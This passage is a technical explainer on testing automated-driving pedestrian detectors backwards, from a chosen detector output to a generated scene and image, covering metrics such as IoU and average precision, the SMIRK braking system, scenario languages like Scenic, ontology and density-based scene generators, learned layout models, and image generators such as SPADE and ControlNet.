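# Testing automated-driving perception backwards: generating scenes from detector outputs to find failures

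## Why work backwards from a detector's output?

An automated vehicle has to know what is around it before it can decide what to do. It uses a detector, a neural network trained to turn camera images or lidar data (distances measured by a laser scanner) into a list of objects, each with a class such as "pedestrian", a position and a confidence. Engineers usually test a detector from input to output. They record a drive, pay people to mark the objects in the recording, run the detector on it and count the differences between its output and the marked objects. In backward testing, the tester starts with an output, for instance "one pedestrian, 40 metres ahead", and builds a scene for which that output is correct. A simulator or a generative network turns the scene into an image. The tester then changes the scene or the image until the detector gets it wrong, and sorts the failures by whether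 they matter for driving.

A detector's mistakes matter because other software acts on them. In *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe a common modular design in which perception identifies objects, planning uses them to choose a path, and control steers and brakes. They cite two accidents as signs that testing still falls short. An Uber test car struck a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a truck against a bright sky. The Uber software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites this sequence in arguing for new ways to verify perception.

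### What can go wrong in an object list

A car with automatic emergency braking is driving along a rural road at 50 km/h, with a pedestrian in its lane 40 metres ahead. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built such a braking system, SMIRK, and documented it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is open source and runs only in a simulator. A radar tracks whatever is ahead and calculates the time to collision. Once that drops below four seconds, the newest camera image goes to a pedestrian detector. A second network rejects images that do not resemble the training data. If the detector finds a pedestrian and the detection passes this check and a few plausibility rules, the car brakes as hard as it can. In the example, the car would reach the pedestrian in 2.9 seconds, so the radar has already triggered the detector, and braking now depends on what the detector finds. Through SMIRK's camera, an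 adult at that distance fills roughly 14 by 40 pixels of a 752 by 480 image.

When the detector finds a pedestrian, it outputs a rectangle around them, called a bounding box. If it outputs no box for a pedestrian who is there, that is a false negative, or miss. A box on an empty stretch of road is a false positive. The detector may also find the pedestrian but put the box in the wrong place, which is a position error, or label the pedestrian as a cyclist.

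Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as a more severe hazard than ghost braking, in which a false alarm makes the car brake hard, but also as easier for the driver to control. The driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but has almost no chance to counteract ghost braking, which can also kill. They therefore set a separate limit for each error. The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and raise at most one false alarm per thousand images within 80 metres. It must also place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.

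### From boxes to a score

The tester first has to decide how closely a reported box must match the pedestrian's true box to count as a detection. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for boxes that match exactly. The threshold is commonly 0.5, but *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives 0.75 for stricter uses such as automated driving.

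Suppose the detector's box has the right size, 14 by 40 pixels, but is five pixels too far to the side. The detected and true boxes share 9 × 40 = 360 pixels and together cover 560 + 560 − 360 = 760, so the IoU is 0.47 and the match fails. This counts as an error in the test, although five pixels at 40 metres are only about 22 centimetres, well inside SMIRK's limit of 50.

The type of error depends on the rules for matching and counting boxes. The failed match is both a false positive and a false negative under the definitions in Hoss's *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023), because neither box has a partner. Borg and colleagues count only a false positive. Another common rule accepts any box whose centre lies within two metres of the true one, so a tester using it would find no error. None of these schemes includes true negatives, because nobody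 can count the places where a detector correctly reported nothing, so SMIRK's limit on false alarms is a number per image rather than a rate.

Two ratios summarise the counts. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If the tester accepts only boxes with high confidence, false alarms fall and misses rise, so precision usually increases while recall decreases. Average precision (AP) combines the two ratios across confidence cut-offs. As *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) explains, the tester ranks all boxes of one class by confidence, moves the cut-off down the ranking to obtain precision as a function of recall, and calculates AP from that function. The mean over all classes is mAP. On COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, testers conventionally also average over ten IoU thresholds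 from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher. By that measure, the four sizes of the real-time detector in *GTR* (2026) score between 53.6 and 59.4 out of 100.

Such numbers rank detectors against each other, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cautions that they give relatively little information about any one detector's absolute performance. An average can also hide failures concentrated in a few images. SMIRK's detector had a recall of 99.9% on 139,526 internal test images. Recall was 78% on the 778 images in which the pedestrian's box touched the edge of the picture, where a pedestrian stepping in from the side first appears. Those images made up about half a per cent of the set and contained 169 of the 191 misses.

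### Why recordings are not enough

Borg and colleagues could find that weak spot because they had generated the images themselves and knew where every pedestrian stood. This is harder with recordings, partly because dangerous moments are rare. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) relays an argument that society will accept automated vehicles only if safety-critical failures occur about once in a billion hours. To show that by driving alone, 10,000 cars would have to drive day and night for more than eleven years without one such failure, and arguably again after each software change. Public data sets do not focus on danger either, since their makers mostly want a varied mix of road users for ranking algorithms. Foretellix, a company that makes verification tools for automated vehicles, complained in a January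 2017 blog post that testers can replay only what somebody recorded, so they cannot test hilly roads unless someone has recorded a hilly drive, and that a new arrangement of sensors may mean recording everything again.

People draw the label boxes, usually with help from slower software that can use data from before and after each moment, and these labels also contain errors. *Automatic generation of ground truth for the evaluation of obstacle detection* (2018) describes a way to avoid "painstaking manual labelling" by using several automated prototypes that track their own positions. This works for vehicles that carry the equipment. Hoss and colleagues note that a pedestrian can wear it as a backpack, but then looks different to the sensors under test.

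The most fundamental difficulty is that nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Rules cover the concept only in part, so developers specify it through examples in the training set. In *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues (2021) conclude from this that a complete specification is out of reach, that testing on held-out data mainly measures the average case, and that testers need several test sets for different purposes.

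*Generate and Verify* (2020) makes a more general objection, that any finite set of images gives an incomplete picture of how a network behaves. This also applies to generated images, because a tester can only sample a finite number of them, and detectors can react sharply to small changes that fall between the samples. But a generator lets the tester choose which images to sample and make more wherever the detector looks weak.

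### The right answer comes first

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines the correct output for a test input. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle is simply the rule that input i should produce i². When no such rule exists, a person has to check the output, as Barr, Harman and colleagues describe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Decades of work have produced good ways to generate test inputs automatically, but none of them determines what the output should be. The problem was still open for perception in 2022, when *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* found automatic labelling that worked only for networks that assign a class to each pixel.

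Working backwards avoids the problem because the tester chooses the answer before creating the input. Someone testing a program that factors large numbers can do the same by multiplying two primes and giving the program the product. Multiplying is much easier than factoring, and the tester knows the correct answer without having to factor the number.

Let s be a scene description, a machine-readable list of everything needed to produce the image: the road, the pedestrian's position, clothing and pose, the light, and the camera. A generator g turns s into an image g(s), and the detector f turns that image into an output y = f(g(s)). The right answer, r(s), can be computed without a detector, because s includes the pedestrian's position and geometry gives the bounding box. The test counts a failing case when f(g(s)) and r(s) differ by more than a stated tolerance.

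Hoss and colleagues sort the literature by the three things any perception test needs: a scenario, a reference for the true state of the world, and metrics with pass criteria. They reserve "ground truth" for a perfect description of that state and say that labels on recordings only approximate it. In backward testing, s supplies both the scenario and the reference. For SMIRK, scripts varied the pedestrian's appearance, speed, direction and distance across 4,928 scenarios, and the simulator produced a pixel-exact outline of the pedestrian with each image. In their system tests, Borg and colleagues could randomly shift all the numerical settings by up to 10% and still know whether the car should brake without looking at the scene.

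Labels from a simulator are not always free. Some simulators produce images without labels, and for these *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) recommends that engineers label a few images from each group of similar failures by hand. Even with labels, somebody has to write the rule r. In one SMIRK image, the detector's box scored an IoU of only 0.3, apparently because a single pixel of the pedestrian below the visible arm had stretched the true box far beyond the part anyone could see. The scene description also includes pedestrians completely hidden behind a truck, and the tester has to decide whether the detector should report them. Most importantly, r(s) is the right answer for the image only if the image shows what s describes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) counts 107 studies that compare sensor data or perception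 results between simulation and reality, and 23 studies of the gap that report no metric.

### Two meanings of "desired output"

The output from which the tester starts can be a correct answer or a mistake, and the two call for different work.

To start from a correct answer, the tester fixes y, such as one pedestrian 40 metres ahead, and looks for a scene s with r(s) = y. The tester has to invert only r, the rule that reads the answer off the scene, not the neural network. Inverting r is fairly easy, although a great many scenes share the same answer. The tester runs the detector only afterwards, to check whether f(g(s)) equals y and still does as the scene changes.

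To start from a mistake, the tester picks an output y, such as "pedestrian ahead", and looks for a scene description s with an empty road for which the detector still outputs y. In symbols, f(g(s)) = y but r(s) ≠ y. The set of all inputs that a function maps to a given output is called the output's preimage. For a neural network, this set has no simple description, so the tester has to find its members by searching. It helps to search scene descriptions rather than raw pixels, because an image that the detector classifies as a pedestrian may look like nothing to a person, and without an s there is no right answer r(s) to compare with the output.

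SMIRK is a small example of this. Borg and colleagues moved simple geometric shapes across a simulated road. Within 80 metres, the detector alone produced 444 false positives in 105,588 images, about four times the permitted number, and cones caused twice as many as spheres. The second network then rejected every shape, but the test included only shapes the team had thought of. A search for false positives can find only those that the generator can draw, and a simulator shows only what a script puts there. The team reports that this made its range of non-pedestrian objects very limited.

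### The three stages with one pedestrian

In the braking example, the tester first builds the scene. The desired output is a pedestrian in the lane at 40 metres. The scene description adds details that the output doesn't specify: an adult in a dark coat, walking from left to right, on a dry road at noon. The generator renders the image, and the detector finds the pedestrian. If the detector had missed the pedestrian, the tester would already have a failing case.

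The tester then perturbs the scene or the image. Scene changes include moving the pedestrian towards the edge of the picture, changing the colour of the coat to match the field behind, and lowering the sun. After each one, r(s) gives the new correct answer. If the tester changes only the image, for example by adding the blur of a dirty lens, the old answer stays correct as long as the pedestrian remains recognisable. A search procedure repeatedly applies such changes and keeps those that lower the detector's confidence, until the box disappears or its error exceeds the tolerance.

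The last stage is triage. Suppose the search returns three failing cases. In the first, the image is so dark that no person could make out a pedestrian, so the test is invalid and gives no information about the detector. In the second, the box is five pixels to the side. This test is valid, but the car would still brake, as it would have for the SMIRK boxes with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.4 that were counted as false positives. In the third, the pedestrian is plainly visible, but the detector returns nothing and the car does not brake. Only the third failure is relevant, and box scores are not enough to identify it. As Hoss points out, a miss can be harmless if the object is far enough away, and a correct match can be dangerous if the estimated speed is wrong.

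### Where the idea comes from

The method developed in several fields at once and has no agreed name. Software engineers call it search-based testing, formal verification researchers call it falsification, and computer vision researchers speak of semantic adversarial examples. In an early academic version, Dreossi and Ghosh (2017) used an image generator to look for blind spots in image classifiers. By 2025, Song and colleagues had gathered 91 studies on generative AI for testing automated driving, most of them about generating or altering traffic scenarios.

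The Foretellix post is older than most of this work and describes the generator, but not the whole method. Foretellix drew a module called "objects to sensor inputs", which is g, and wrote that nobody knew how to build a good one. It also described generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make images that another will classify as, say, a cat. This is close to starting from a wanted output, but Foretellix suggested these networks as a possible source of realistic input. The classifier helps to train the generator and is not the system under test. The verification Foretellix had in mind runs forwards, from scenario to sensor data to the vehicle's reaction. The post does not propose choosing a detector's output and working back to a scene, or sorting the failures that result.

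## How does a desired output become a full scene description?

A desired output such as "one pedestrian, 40 metres ahead" leaves most of the scene description unspecified. The tester has to fill in the rest while keeping the desired output correct for the scene.

### One box, many pedestrians

An output may leave even the pedestrian's distance open. In a pinhole camera, the simplest model of a camera, all light passes through a single point. An object of height H at distance Z then appears in the image with a height of

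h = F × H / Z,

where F is the focal length in pixels. Let F be 1,000. An adult of 1.75 m standing 25 m away has a box 1,000 × 1.75 / 25 = 70 pixels high. A child of 1.2 m has the same 70-pixel box at a distance of about 17 m.

The box's position in the image is a further clue. If the camera looks straight ahead from 1.5 m above a flat road, the adult's feet appear 60 pixels below the horizon and the child's about 88. But if the road rises by 47 cm on the way to the child, the child's feet also appear 60 pixels down, and the two boxes have the same top and bottom edges. A tester who starts from a box in the image therefore has to choose the person's height, their distance and the road's slope together.

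Some detectors output positions in metres, which fixes the pedestrian's distance. The output leaves the coat, the time of day and the houses behind the pedestrian unspecified, as it should, because a good detector gives the same output whatever the pedestrian is wearing. The set of all scenes whose correct output is y is the preimage of y under the rule r, written r⁻¹(y) = {s : r(s) = y}.

To draw test scenes from this set, the tester also needs to decide how often each one should come up. Let p(s) be the probability of a scene before anyone has fixed the output. Once the output is y, the probability of every scene with a different answer drops to zero, and the others keep their relative weights:

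p(s | y) = p(s) / P(r(s) = y) if r(s) = y, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose pedestrians are equally likely to stand anywhere along the road, and 90% are 1.75 m adults while the rest are 1.2 m children. About 93% of the scenes in which the box height rounds to 70 pixels then contain an adult. The share is above 90% because an adult's box rounds to 70 pixels along 36 cm of road, and a child's along only 24 cm. Outside a school, with as many children as adults, the share falls to 59%. The output is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the tester's assumption about the proportion of children.

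Testers have four main ways to state such assumptions. They can write them as a program, as logical rules, or as densities of objects per street, or they can train a network to learn them from recorded traffic.

### Writing the scene as a program

If a program places a dozen cars at random, some will face sideways and others will overlap. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents a programming language for avoiding this. A Scenic program describes a distribution over scenes. The programmer specifies the relations that matter and leaves the rest to chance. One example in the paper describes a badly parked car as seen from another car. After a line that loads a library of roads and vehicles, the code is as follows.

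- `ego = Car` creates the car that carries the camera. Since the line gives no position, Scenic uses the library's default, a random point on a road, with the car facing along the road.
- `spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb` picks a random point on the part of the kerb that the camera can see. The point also has a direction, parallel to the road.
- `badAngle = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg` draws an angle between 10 and 20 degrees and turns it left or right with equal probability.
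- `Car left of spot by 0.5,` creates the parked car, half a metre out from the kerb. Scenic calculates where the car's centre has to be from its width, which depends on the model it has drawn.
- `facing badAngle relative to roadDirection` completes the same statement by turning the car away from the direction of the road.

The program needs no rule against the two cars overlapping, because Scenic prevents overlap by default. Scenic's defaults also require every object to lie inside the permitted area and be visible to the camera. The programmer can add hard requirements, such as `require carB can see ego`, which must hold in every scene.

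A soft requirement, such as `require[0.5]` followed by a condition, only has to hold with at least the stated probability. Scenic enforces the condition with that probability and otherwise ignores it. If the condition would hold in 20% of scenes anyway, `require[0.5]` raises this to 60%, because the condition holds in the 50% of scenes where Scenic enforces it and in a fifth of the rest.

Scenic enforces requirements by rejection sampling. It draws a complete scene and, if the scene breaks a requirement, discards it and draws another. If the requirements contradict each other, the sampler never stops. Before sampling, Scenic also removes regions where an object could not meet the requirements, such as the strip along the edge of the road where part of a car would be off the road. Fremont and colleagues found that every reasonable program they tried needed at most several hundred attempts,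 which took a few seconds, and that removing these regions could cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more.

Adding the desired output as another hard requirement is an inefficient way to hit an exact value, because the sampler must reject nearly every scene. If a 1.75 m adult may stand anywhere between 5 and 50 m away, only about one draw in 126 gives a box that rounds to 70 pixels. With two such pedestrians, it is about one in 16,000. Drawing the pedestrian's height first and calculating the distance from Z = F × H / h takes much less computation. The draw should give more weight to tall pedestrians to allow for the rounding effect above. If the output is already in metres, the tester writes the position into the program. In Scenic, `Car offset by (0, 25)` places a car 25 m straight ahead.

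This makes programs the most precise of the four approaches, but a person has to supply every range, relation and default. To test a car detector, Fremont and colleagues wrote a library for the video game Grand Theft Auto V with 13 equally likely car models, 14 kinds of weather, and car colours based on real statistics. Each choice limits what the test can find. The program above will never produce a car parked at 25 degrees, and if a detector fails only on white vans in snow, finding that failure depends on how often the program's distributions put white vans in snow.

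Language models can do some of the writing. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a system that turns crash reports into programs in an extended version of Scenic. At intersections, the generated scenes kept the collision geometry of the original reports, and in most cases the simulated drives broke as many traffic rules as human assessors expected. This is good evidence that the layouts were faithful, but the pipeline tests driving behavior rather than detection. Crash reports are also biased because they cover only reported crashes.

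Some methods still use simple hand-written rules. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trains driving software for unfamiliar cities. It draws the number of vehicles per kilometre from a distribution fitted to each city, places each vehicle on a random stretch of lane, shifts and turns it slightly, and rejects positions that would cause a collision. Traffic sensors or aerial photographs can supply the vehicle density, so nobody has to record a drive in the city first.

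### Ruling out nonsense with logic

In *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017) observe that experts are good at naming difficult or unlikely scenes but probably won't think of every possible one. They propose storing the experts' knowledge in an ontology, a machine-readable description of the kinds of things that exist and how they can relate to each other. An ontology for traffic might state that a lane is part of a road, that cars drive in lanes and that traffic signs stand beside them. A computer can then combine these elements into scenes that no expert listed. Their method generates scenes as natural-language sentences, so someone still has to convert phrases such as "a car in the right-hand lane" into coordinates.

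Other methods apply such rules to an existing scene. *Contextual Reasoning for Scene Generation* (Bozzato, Eiter and colleagues, 2023) starts from a scene graph, a network in which each node is an object and each link is a relation such as "in front of". It then looks for variations of that scene. Each variation must be realistic, meaning that it agrees with the ontology, and interesting, for example because it contains a cat in the middle of the street. It should also differ from the original as little as possible.

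Bozzato and colleagues write these conditions in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the user states rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. Realism and interest are strict rules, while similarity is a preference, so the solver looks for the solution with the smallest change. Rules can have exceptions in particular contexts. In their example, dogs are generally harmless, but a rule for a more specific context counts them as dangerous and overrides the general rule there. In their example of a diagnosis, a car stops in the wrong place when a junction has both a stop sign and a painted stop line. An engineer who notices this can ask for more scenes with both.

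For backward testing, the desired output could be added as another strict rule. If that output were one pedestrian in the lane, the solver would have to keep the pedestrian there and could change only the surroundings. However, Bozzato and colleagues have built only a deliberately minimal prototype, and people have to write the ontology and define what counts as interesting.

Rules of this kind exclude contradictions well, but they contain no information about frequency. A horse and a lorry can both appear on a motorway, so a generator that treats all permitted combinations as equally likely will produce far too many scenes with horses. The generator is also limited to the ontology's concepts, so if they can't describe a person on an electric scooter, it will never produce one. Finally, a preference for small changes keeps new scenes close to the original recordings, so situations missing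 from the recordings are likely to be missing from the new scenes too.

### Filling a street by density

KI Absicherung, a German research project of companies and universities, worked on methods for validating pedestrian detection in cities. It produced VALERIE, a set of tools that builds urban scenes automatically. *VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023) describes how the tools work. A street generator first lays out the ground from a short description of the width of the road and pavement, the surface materials, and the type of each segment, such as tall houses, suburban homes or a park.

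A second step fills the segments. For each type, the user specifies a density and a list of suitable 3D models, and the tool places cars, plants, street furniture and pedestrians to match. An optional third step varies the finished scene by moving objects or the camera, or by changing the time of day, which also changes the sunlight. The tool records each object's identity, position, distance and angle to the camera. For people, it also records how much of the body other objects hide. The tester can work out r(s) from these records, including for a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car.

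Specifying densities takes less work than writing a program for each scene, because one description can generate any number of different streets, but it gives less control over any single object. A random crowd on the pavement may not include anyone 25 m ahead, so a tester who needs a pedestrian there has to place one directly and let the generator fill in the rest. Placing people independently at random also misses social patterns, such as a parent holding a child's hand, unless somebody writes a rule for them.

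The largest bias probably comes from the library of 3D models. Detailed models of people are expensive to make, so the generator reuses a limited number. In one set-up, VALERIE had about 500 models, including some 180 people, and placed them on flat streets that met at right angles. Grau and Hagn warn that a detector trained on too few different people will learn to recognise those people and little else. Testing with too few people also misses failures, since even ten thousand images of the same 180 people don't test how the detector handles clothes that none of them wear.

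VALERIE's houses are also mainly European in style, and its traffic signs are German. It is unclear how much this matters. Grau and Hagn trained networks on four synthetic data sets and tested them on real images from different parts of the world. The network trained on VALERIE22 did best on the Cityscapes collection of German and other European city streets, on one North American collection and on one from India. It did noticeably less well on another collection with many North American images. These networks labelled every pixel instead of drawing boxes, so the results are only indirect evidence about detectors.

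### Learning layouts from recorded traffic

A network can also use recordings to learn where road users tend to be. In *Generating Driving Scenes with Diffusion*, Pronovost, Wang and Roy (2023) used 6 million scenes from three American cities and a research campus in California. Their generator produces a set of boxes seen from above, each with a position, size and heading, which is the kind of list a perception system passes to the rest of the vehicle.

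The generator has two networks, trained one after the other. The first learned to compress a bird's-eye picture of the vehicles in an area of 100 by 100 m into a small grid of numbers z, and to turn z and a map back into boxes. The second, a diffusion model, learned to recover z from the map and a noisy grid z + σε, where ε is random noise and σ is its strength, which varied during training. To create a new scene, the diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, in 100 steps. The first network then converts the result into boxes, and the generator keeps those to which it assigns a probability above 90%.

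The model learns patterns such as parked cars and queues from the data, so nobody has to write rules for them. It also learns local habits. Pronovost and colleagues compared the positions of generated and real vehicles using a statistical distance, where a lower score means a closer match. A model trained only on Las Vegas scored 0.077 in Las Vegas but 0.218 on the Californian campus. A model trained on all four places scored 0.078 and 0.060. Only a model trained on data from Las Vegas produced the line of taxis outside a hotel. A model trained only on Las Vegas is therefore unlikely to generate scenes typical of Hamburg.

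Two other limitations matter more for testing a detector. The model generates only vehicles, because each cell of its output covers about 1.5 m, which is too coarse for pedestrians. The boxes in its training data also came from the perception system on the recording vehicles. If that system tended to miss a certain kind of vehicle, the generator will seldom produce that kind, even though it is the kind somebody testing a detector would want to see. The developers instead intended the model for testing prediction and planning software, which takes boxes rather than images as input.

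The model also takes only a map as input, so a tester cannot ask for a car 25 m ahead. Backward testing needs a controllable generator, which a user can steer towards given constraints. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) places controllable generators at one end of a spectrum and generators that only sample from what they have learned, like this model, at the other.

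*Scenario Diffusion* (Pronovost, Ganesina and colleagues, 2023) takes descriptions of some road users, using features such as position, heading, size and speed, and adds the others. During training, the researchers hid a random share of the descriptions, so the model learned to invent road users that nobody had described. A separate setting controls how many it adds, from an average of 0.4 to 12.6 per scene.

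This comes close to filling in a scene around a desired output, but it gives the tester only approximate control. About 97% of the described road users appeared in the generated scenes. If omissions are independent, all the road users in a list of ten would appear in only about 74% of scenes. Even at the lowest setting, the model sometimes adds a road user the tester did not ask for.

Later models cover more kinds of road user. *Scenario Dreamer* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2025) includes pedestrians and generates lanes as well as boxes. The user can supply a map or set the number of lanes and objects. Earlier systems often drew the whole scene as an image and used much of their computation on empty pixels, while Scenario Dreamer works directly on the list of boxes and lanes. On the nuPlan data set, 9.3% of its vehicles overlapped with another road user, compared with 21.2% for the best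 version of SLEDGE, an older generator. Scenario Dreamer's traffic lights did not always make sense.

*Top-down Traffic Scenario Generation via Joint Initial-Goal Diffusion and Trajectory Infilling* (Lee, Pant and Fischmeister, 2026) gives each road user a destination as well as a starting point, so that a tester can see why a car is where it is. Its model, TrafficDiffuser, matched real speeds much better than earlier models. But 9.8% of its road users collided at the start of the scene, compared with 0.5% in the recorded data and 4.2% for the group's previous model. It also placed 5.1% off the road, compared with 1.7% in the recordings. Lee and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to a coarser encoding of the map.

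They obtained these figures without guidance, a technique that could reduce collisions and improve control. The user writes a cost function, such as one that grows as two cars get closer, and after each denoising step the generator shifts the scene to lower the cost. A cost based on a pedestrian's distance from the desired position would move the pedestrian towards that position. The tester would still have to check the result, since guidance only makes the wanted layout more likely.

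### Control, realism and coverage

The four approaches fail in different places, as the table shows.

| Approach | What people must supply | Control over the desired output | Realism | What is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario program | Ranges, relations, object library | Exact | Depends on the author's rules | Arrangements the author did not think of |
| Ontology or scene graph | Concepts, relations, exceptions | Exact for relations, but coordinates come later | No contradictions, but no sense of what is common | Anything without a concept |
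| Density-based generator | Street types, densities, 3D models | Exact only for objects placed directly | Plausible streets with repeated models | People and objects outside the library |
| Learned layout generator | Recorded scenes and maps | Approximate | Close to recorded traffic on average, with some collisions | Rare events and unrecorded places |

Developers mostly measure the realism of learned layouts by comparing averages and distributions, such as those of speeds or distances between cars. A model can do well on these measures and still produce individual scenes that could not happen. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that scenarios may look realistic and still be unsuitable for industrial testing. Overlapping cars are easy to detect and reject, but a traffic light that shows green in all directions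 is harder to catch without a written rule against it, which an ontology can provide.

It therefore makes sense to combine the approaches. A tester can fix the pedestrian by calculation or in a program, let a learned model add the surrounding traffic, and use logical rules to reject impossible results. *X-Scene* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) already combines several of these steps. A language model expands a short request into a detailed description, using similar scenes from existing data sets as examples. The system turns the description into a scene graph, and a diffusion model converts the graph into a layout. The diffusion model starts with seven random numbers for each object, covering its centre, dimensions and orientation, and a set of random points for each lane. The user can also skip the text and enter the boxes directly, which is the better option when the desired output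 is already a list of boxes.

Most systems that generate images from a layout keep the boxes fixed while they create the rest of the scene. *USR-Drive* (2026) instead generates the boxes and the 3D geometry together, because a system with fixed boxes cannot correct one that does not fit the scene around it. Fixed boxes are an advantage for backward testing because the tester knows that the desired output has not changed. If the generator can adjust the boxes, the tester has to take the correct answer from their final version.

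Anything a generator adds to the scene can also change the correct answer. An extra car changes "one pedestrian" to "one pedestrian and one car", and an extra bus may hide the pedestrian completely. Before producing any sensor data, the tester should calculate r(s) for the finished scene and reject the scene if r(s) no longer matches the desired output. If the desired output covers only part of the scene, the tester can keep the additions and update the list of correct objects.

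## How is the scene description turned into sensor data?

The generator g turns the completed scene description s into a camera image or lidar data. It can be a graphics engine, which renders the image from 3D models, or a generative network, which produces it from a layout of labels or boxes. A tester can also rebuild a recorded drive in 3D, move the vehicles in it and render new images. These approaches differ in how reliably the image matches s. If the generator leaves out a pedestrian that s includes, the test wrongly counts a miss by the detector.

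### Graphics engines

A graphics engine works with 3D models, each a mesh of small triangles with a material. The scene description gives the position of every model, light and camera. For each pixel, the engine finds the nearest surface along the line of sight and calculates its colour. In the simplest lighting model, a matt surface has

brightness = reflectance × light intensity × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the light and a line perpendicular to the surface. Suppose the sun is behind the camera and sinks from 60 to 10 degrees above the horizon. For the front of a pedestrian's coat, cos θ rises from 0.50 to 0.98. For the flat road it falls from 0.87 to 0.17. One changed number in s therefore makes the coat brighter and the road darker, even before the engine allows for the weaker evening light.

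The engine also records which model each pixel shows, so it can output an exact outline of the pedestrian along with the image. SMIRK's simulator produced its labels this way.

An engine renders only what somebody has modelled, so worn lane markings, dirt on the lens, sensor noise and the camera's own image processing are missing unless somebody adds them. Light that bounces off several surfaces takes a lot of computation, so real-time engines usually approximate it. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) credits CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, with precise control over traffic and geometry, but *V2VCrafter* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points to a persistent gap between its images and real ones.

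### Drawing an image from a label map

Generative networks learn what streets look like from photographs, so nobody has to model every material. The tester supplies a layout, often a label map m that gives the class of each pixel, such as road, car or person.

Early systems mostly used generative adversarial networks. A generator G turns the label map and some random numbers z into an image, while a second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an image is real. The usual training loss is

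L = E[log D(x | m)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z | m)))],

where x is a real photograph and E stands for the average over the training data. Training adjusts D to raise L and G to lower it, so G gets better at producing images that D accepts as real.

The layout can get lost on its way through G. Many networks normalise their intermediate values by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the whole map is labelled "road", every position has the same value, and subtracting the mean leaves zero everywhere. A map labelled "grass" also becomes zero everywhere, so the network can no longer distinguish the two. Park, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Image Synthesis with Spatially-Adaptive Normalization*, solved this by adding the layout after the normalisation. Their layer replaces each value h with

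γ(m) × (h − μ) / σ + β(m),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation. A small network calculates γ and β from the label map separately for each position, so a pixel labelled "person" gets different treatment from the road beside it.

Park and colleagues then ran a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, on their generated German street scenes. Its labels matched the original maps with a mean IoU of 62.3 out of 100, compared with 58.3 for the earlier generator pix2pixHD. Another system, SIMS, which assembles images from pieces of real photographs, produced images that were closer to real ones by a standard statistical measure than those of Park and colleagues, but its mean IoU was only 47.2. It often had no piece that fitted the requested shape, so it used one that didn't. A generator can therefore produce convincing images with the wrong contents, which would be useless for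 backward testing.

Unusual layouts are also a problem, because perturbing scenes produces many of them. In *Learning to generate training datasets for robust semantic segmentation*, Hariat, Laurent and colleagues (2023) report that adversarially trained generators may produce artefacts when the label map contains anomalies. They propose testing generators on altered maps, such as ones with cyclists and road signs in odd places, or with the shapes of bears and cows, which were absent from the training data. They also built a more robust generator, but a tester would still be wise to run this check before attributing failures on strange scenes to the detector.

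### Diffusion models and ControlNet

Besides layouts, diffusion models can create images, such as a street scene from a written prompt. But text does not specify a spatial layout (*Text2Thermal*, 2026), so "a pedestrian ahead" could produce a person anywhere in the lane. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which lets an existing diffusion model take a layout as input without retraining the original network.

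They used Stable Diffusion, which first compresses a 512 by 512 pixel image into a 64 by 64 grid. During training, the system adds random noise ε to the compressed image and asks a network to predict that noise. The loss is

L = E[‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c_t, c_f)‖²].

Here z_t is the grid after t rounds of noise, c_t is the encoded text, c_f is the encoded layout and ε_θ is the network's prediction. The layout is only an input to the prediction. The loss has no term that measures whether a requested pedestrian is present, so the network learns to follow the layout only because this helps it predict the noise.

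ControlNet freezes the original network and makes a trainable copy of its first half, the encoder, and of its middle block. If F is one frozen block with input x, the combined output is

y = F(x) + Z₂(F_copy(x + Z₁(c))),

where c is the encoded layout. Z₁ and Z₂ are simple layers whose weights all start at zero. Before training, the added term is therefore zero and the model still produces its usual images. As training changes the weights, the copy begins to influence the result. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened abruptly. The model usually ignored the layout for thousands of training steps and then suddenly followed it, in most cases before step 10,000.

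An image generated from a layout may not reproduce it exactly. Zhang and colleagues generated images from the label maps of ADE20K, a varied collection of indoor and outdoor photographs, and used a segmentation network to recover the labels. The recovered labels matched the label maps with an IoU of 0.35, compared with 0.58 when the network was run on the original photographs. Part of the difference may come from the network performing worse on generated images, but a tester can't assume that every label is right for the generated image.

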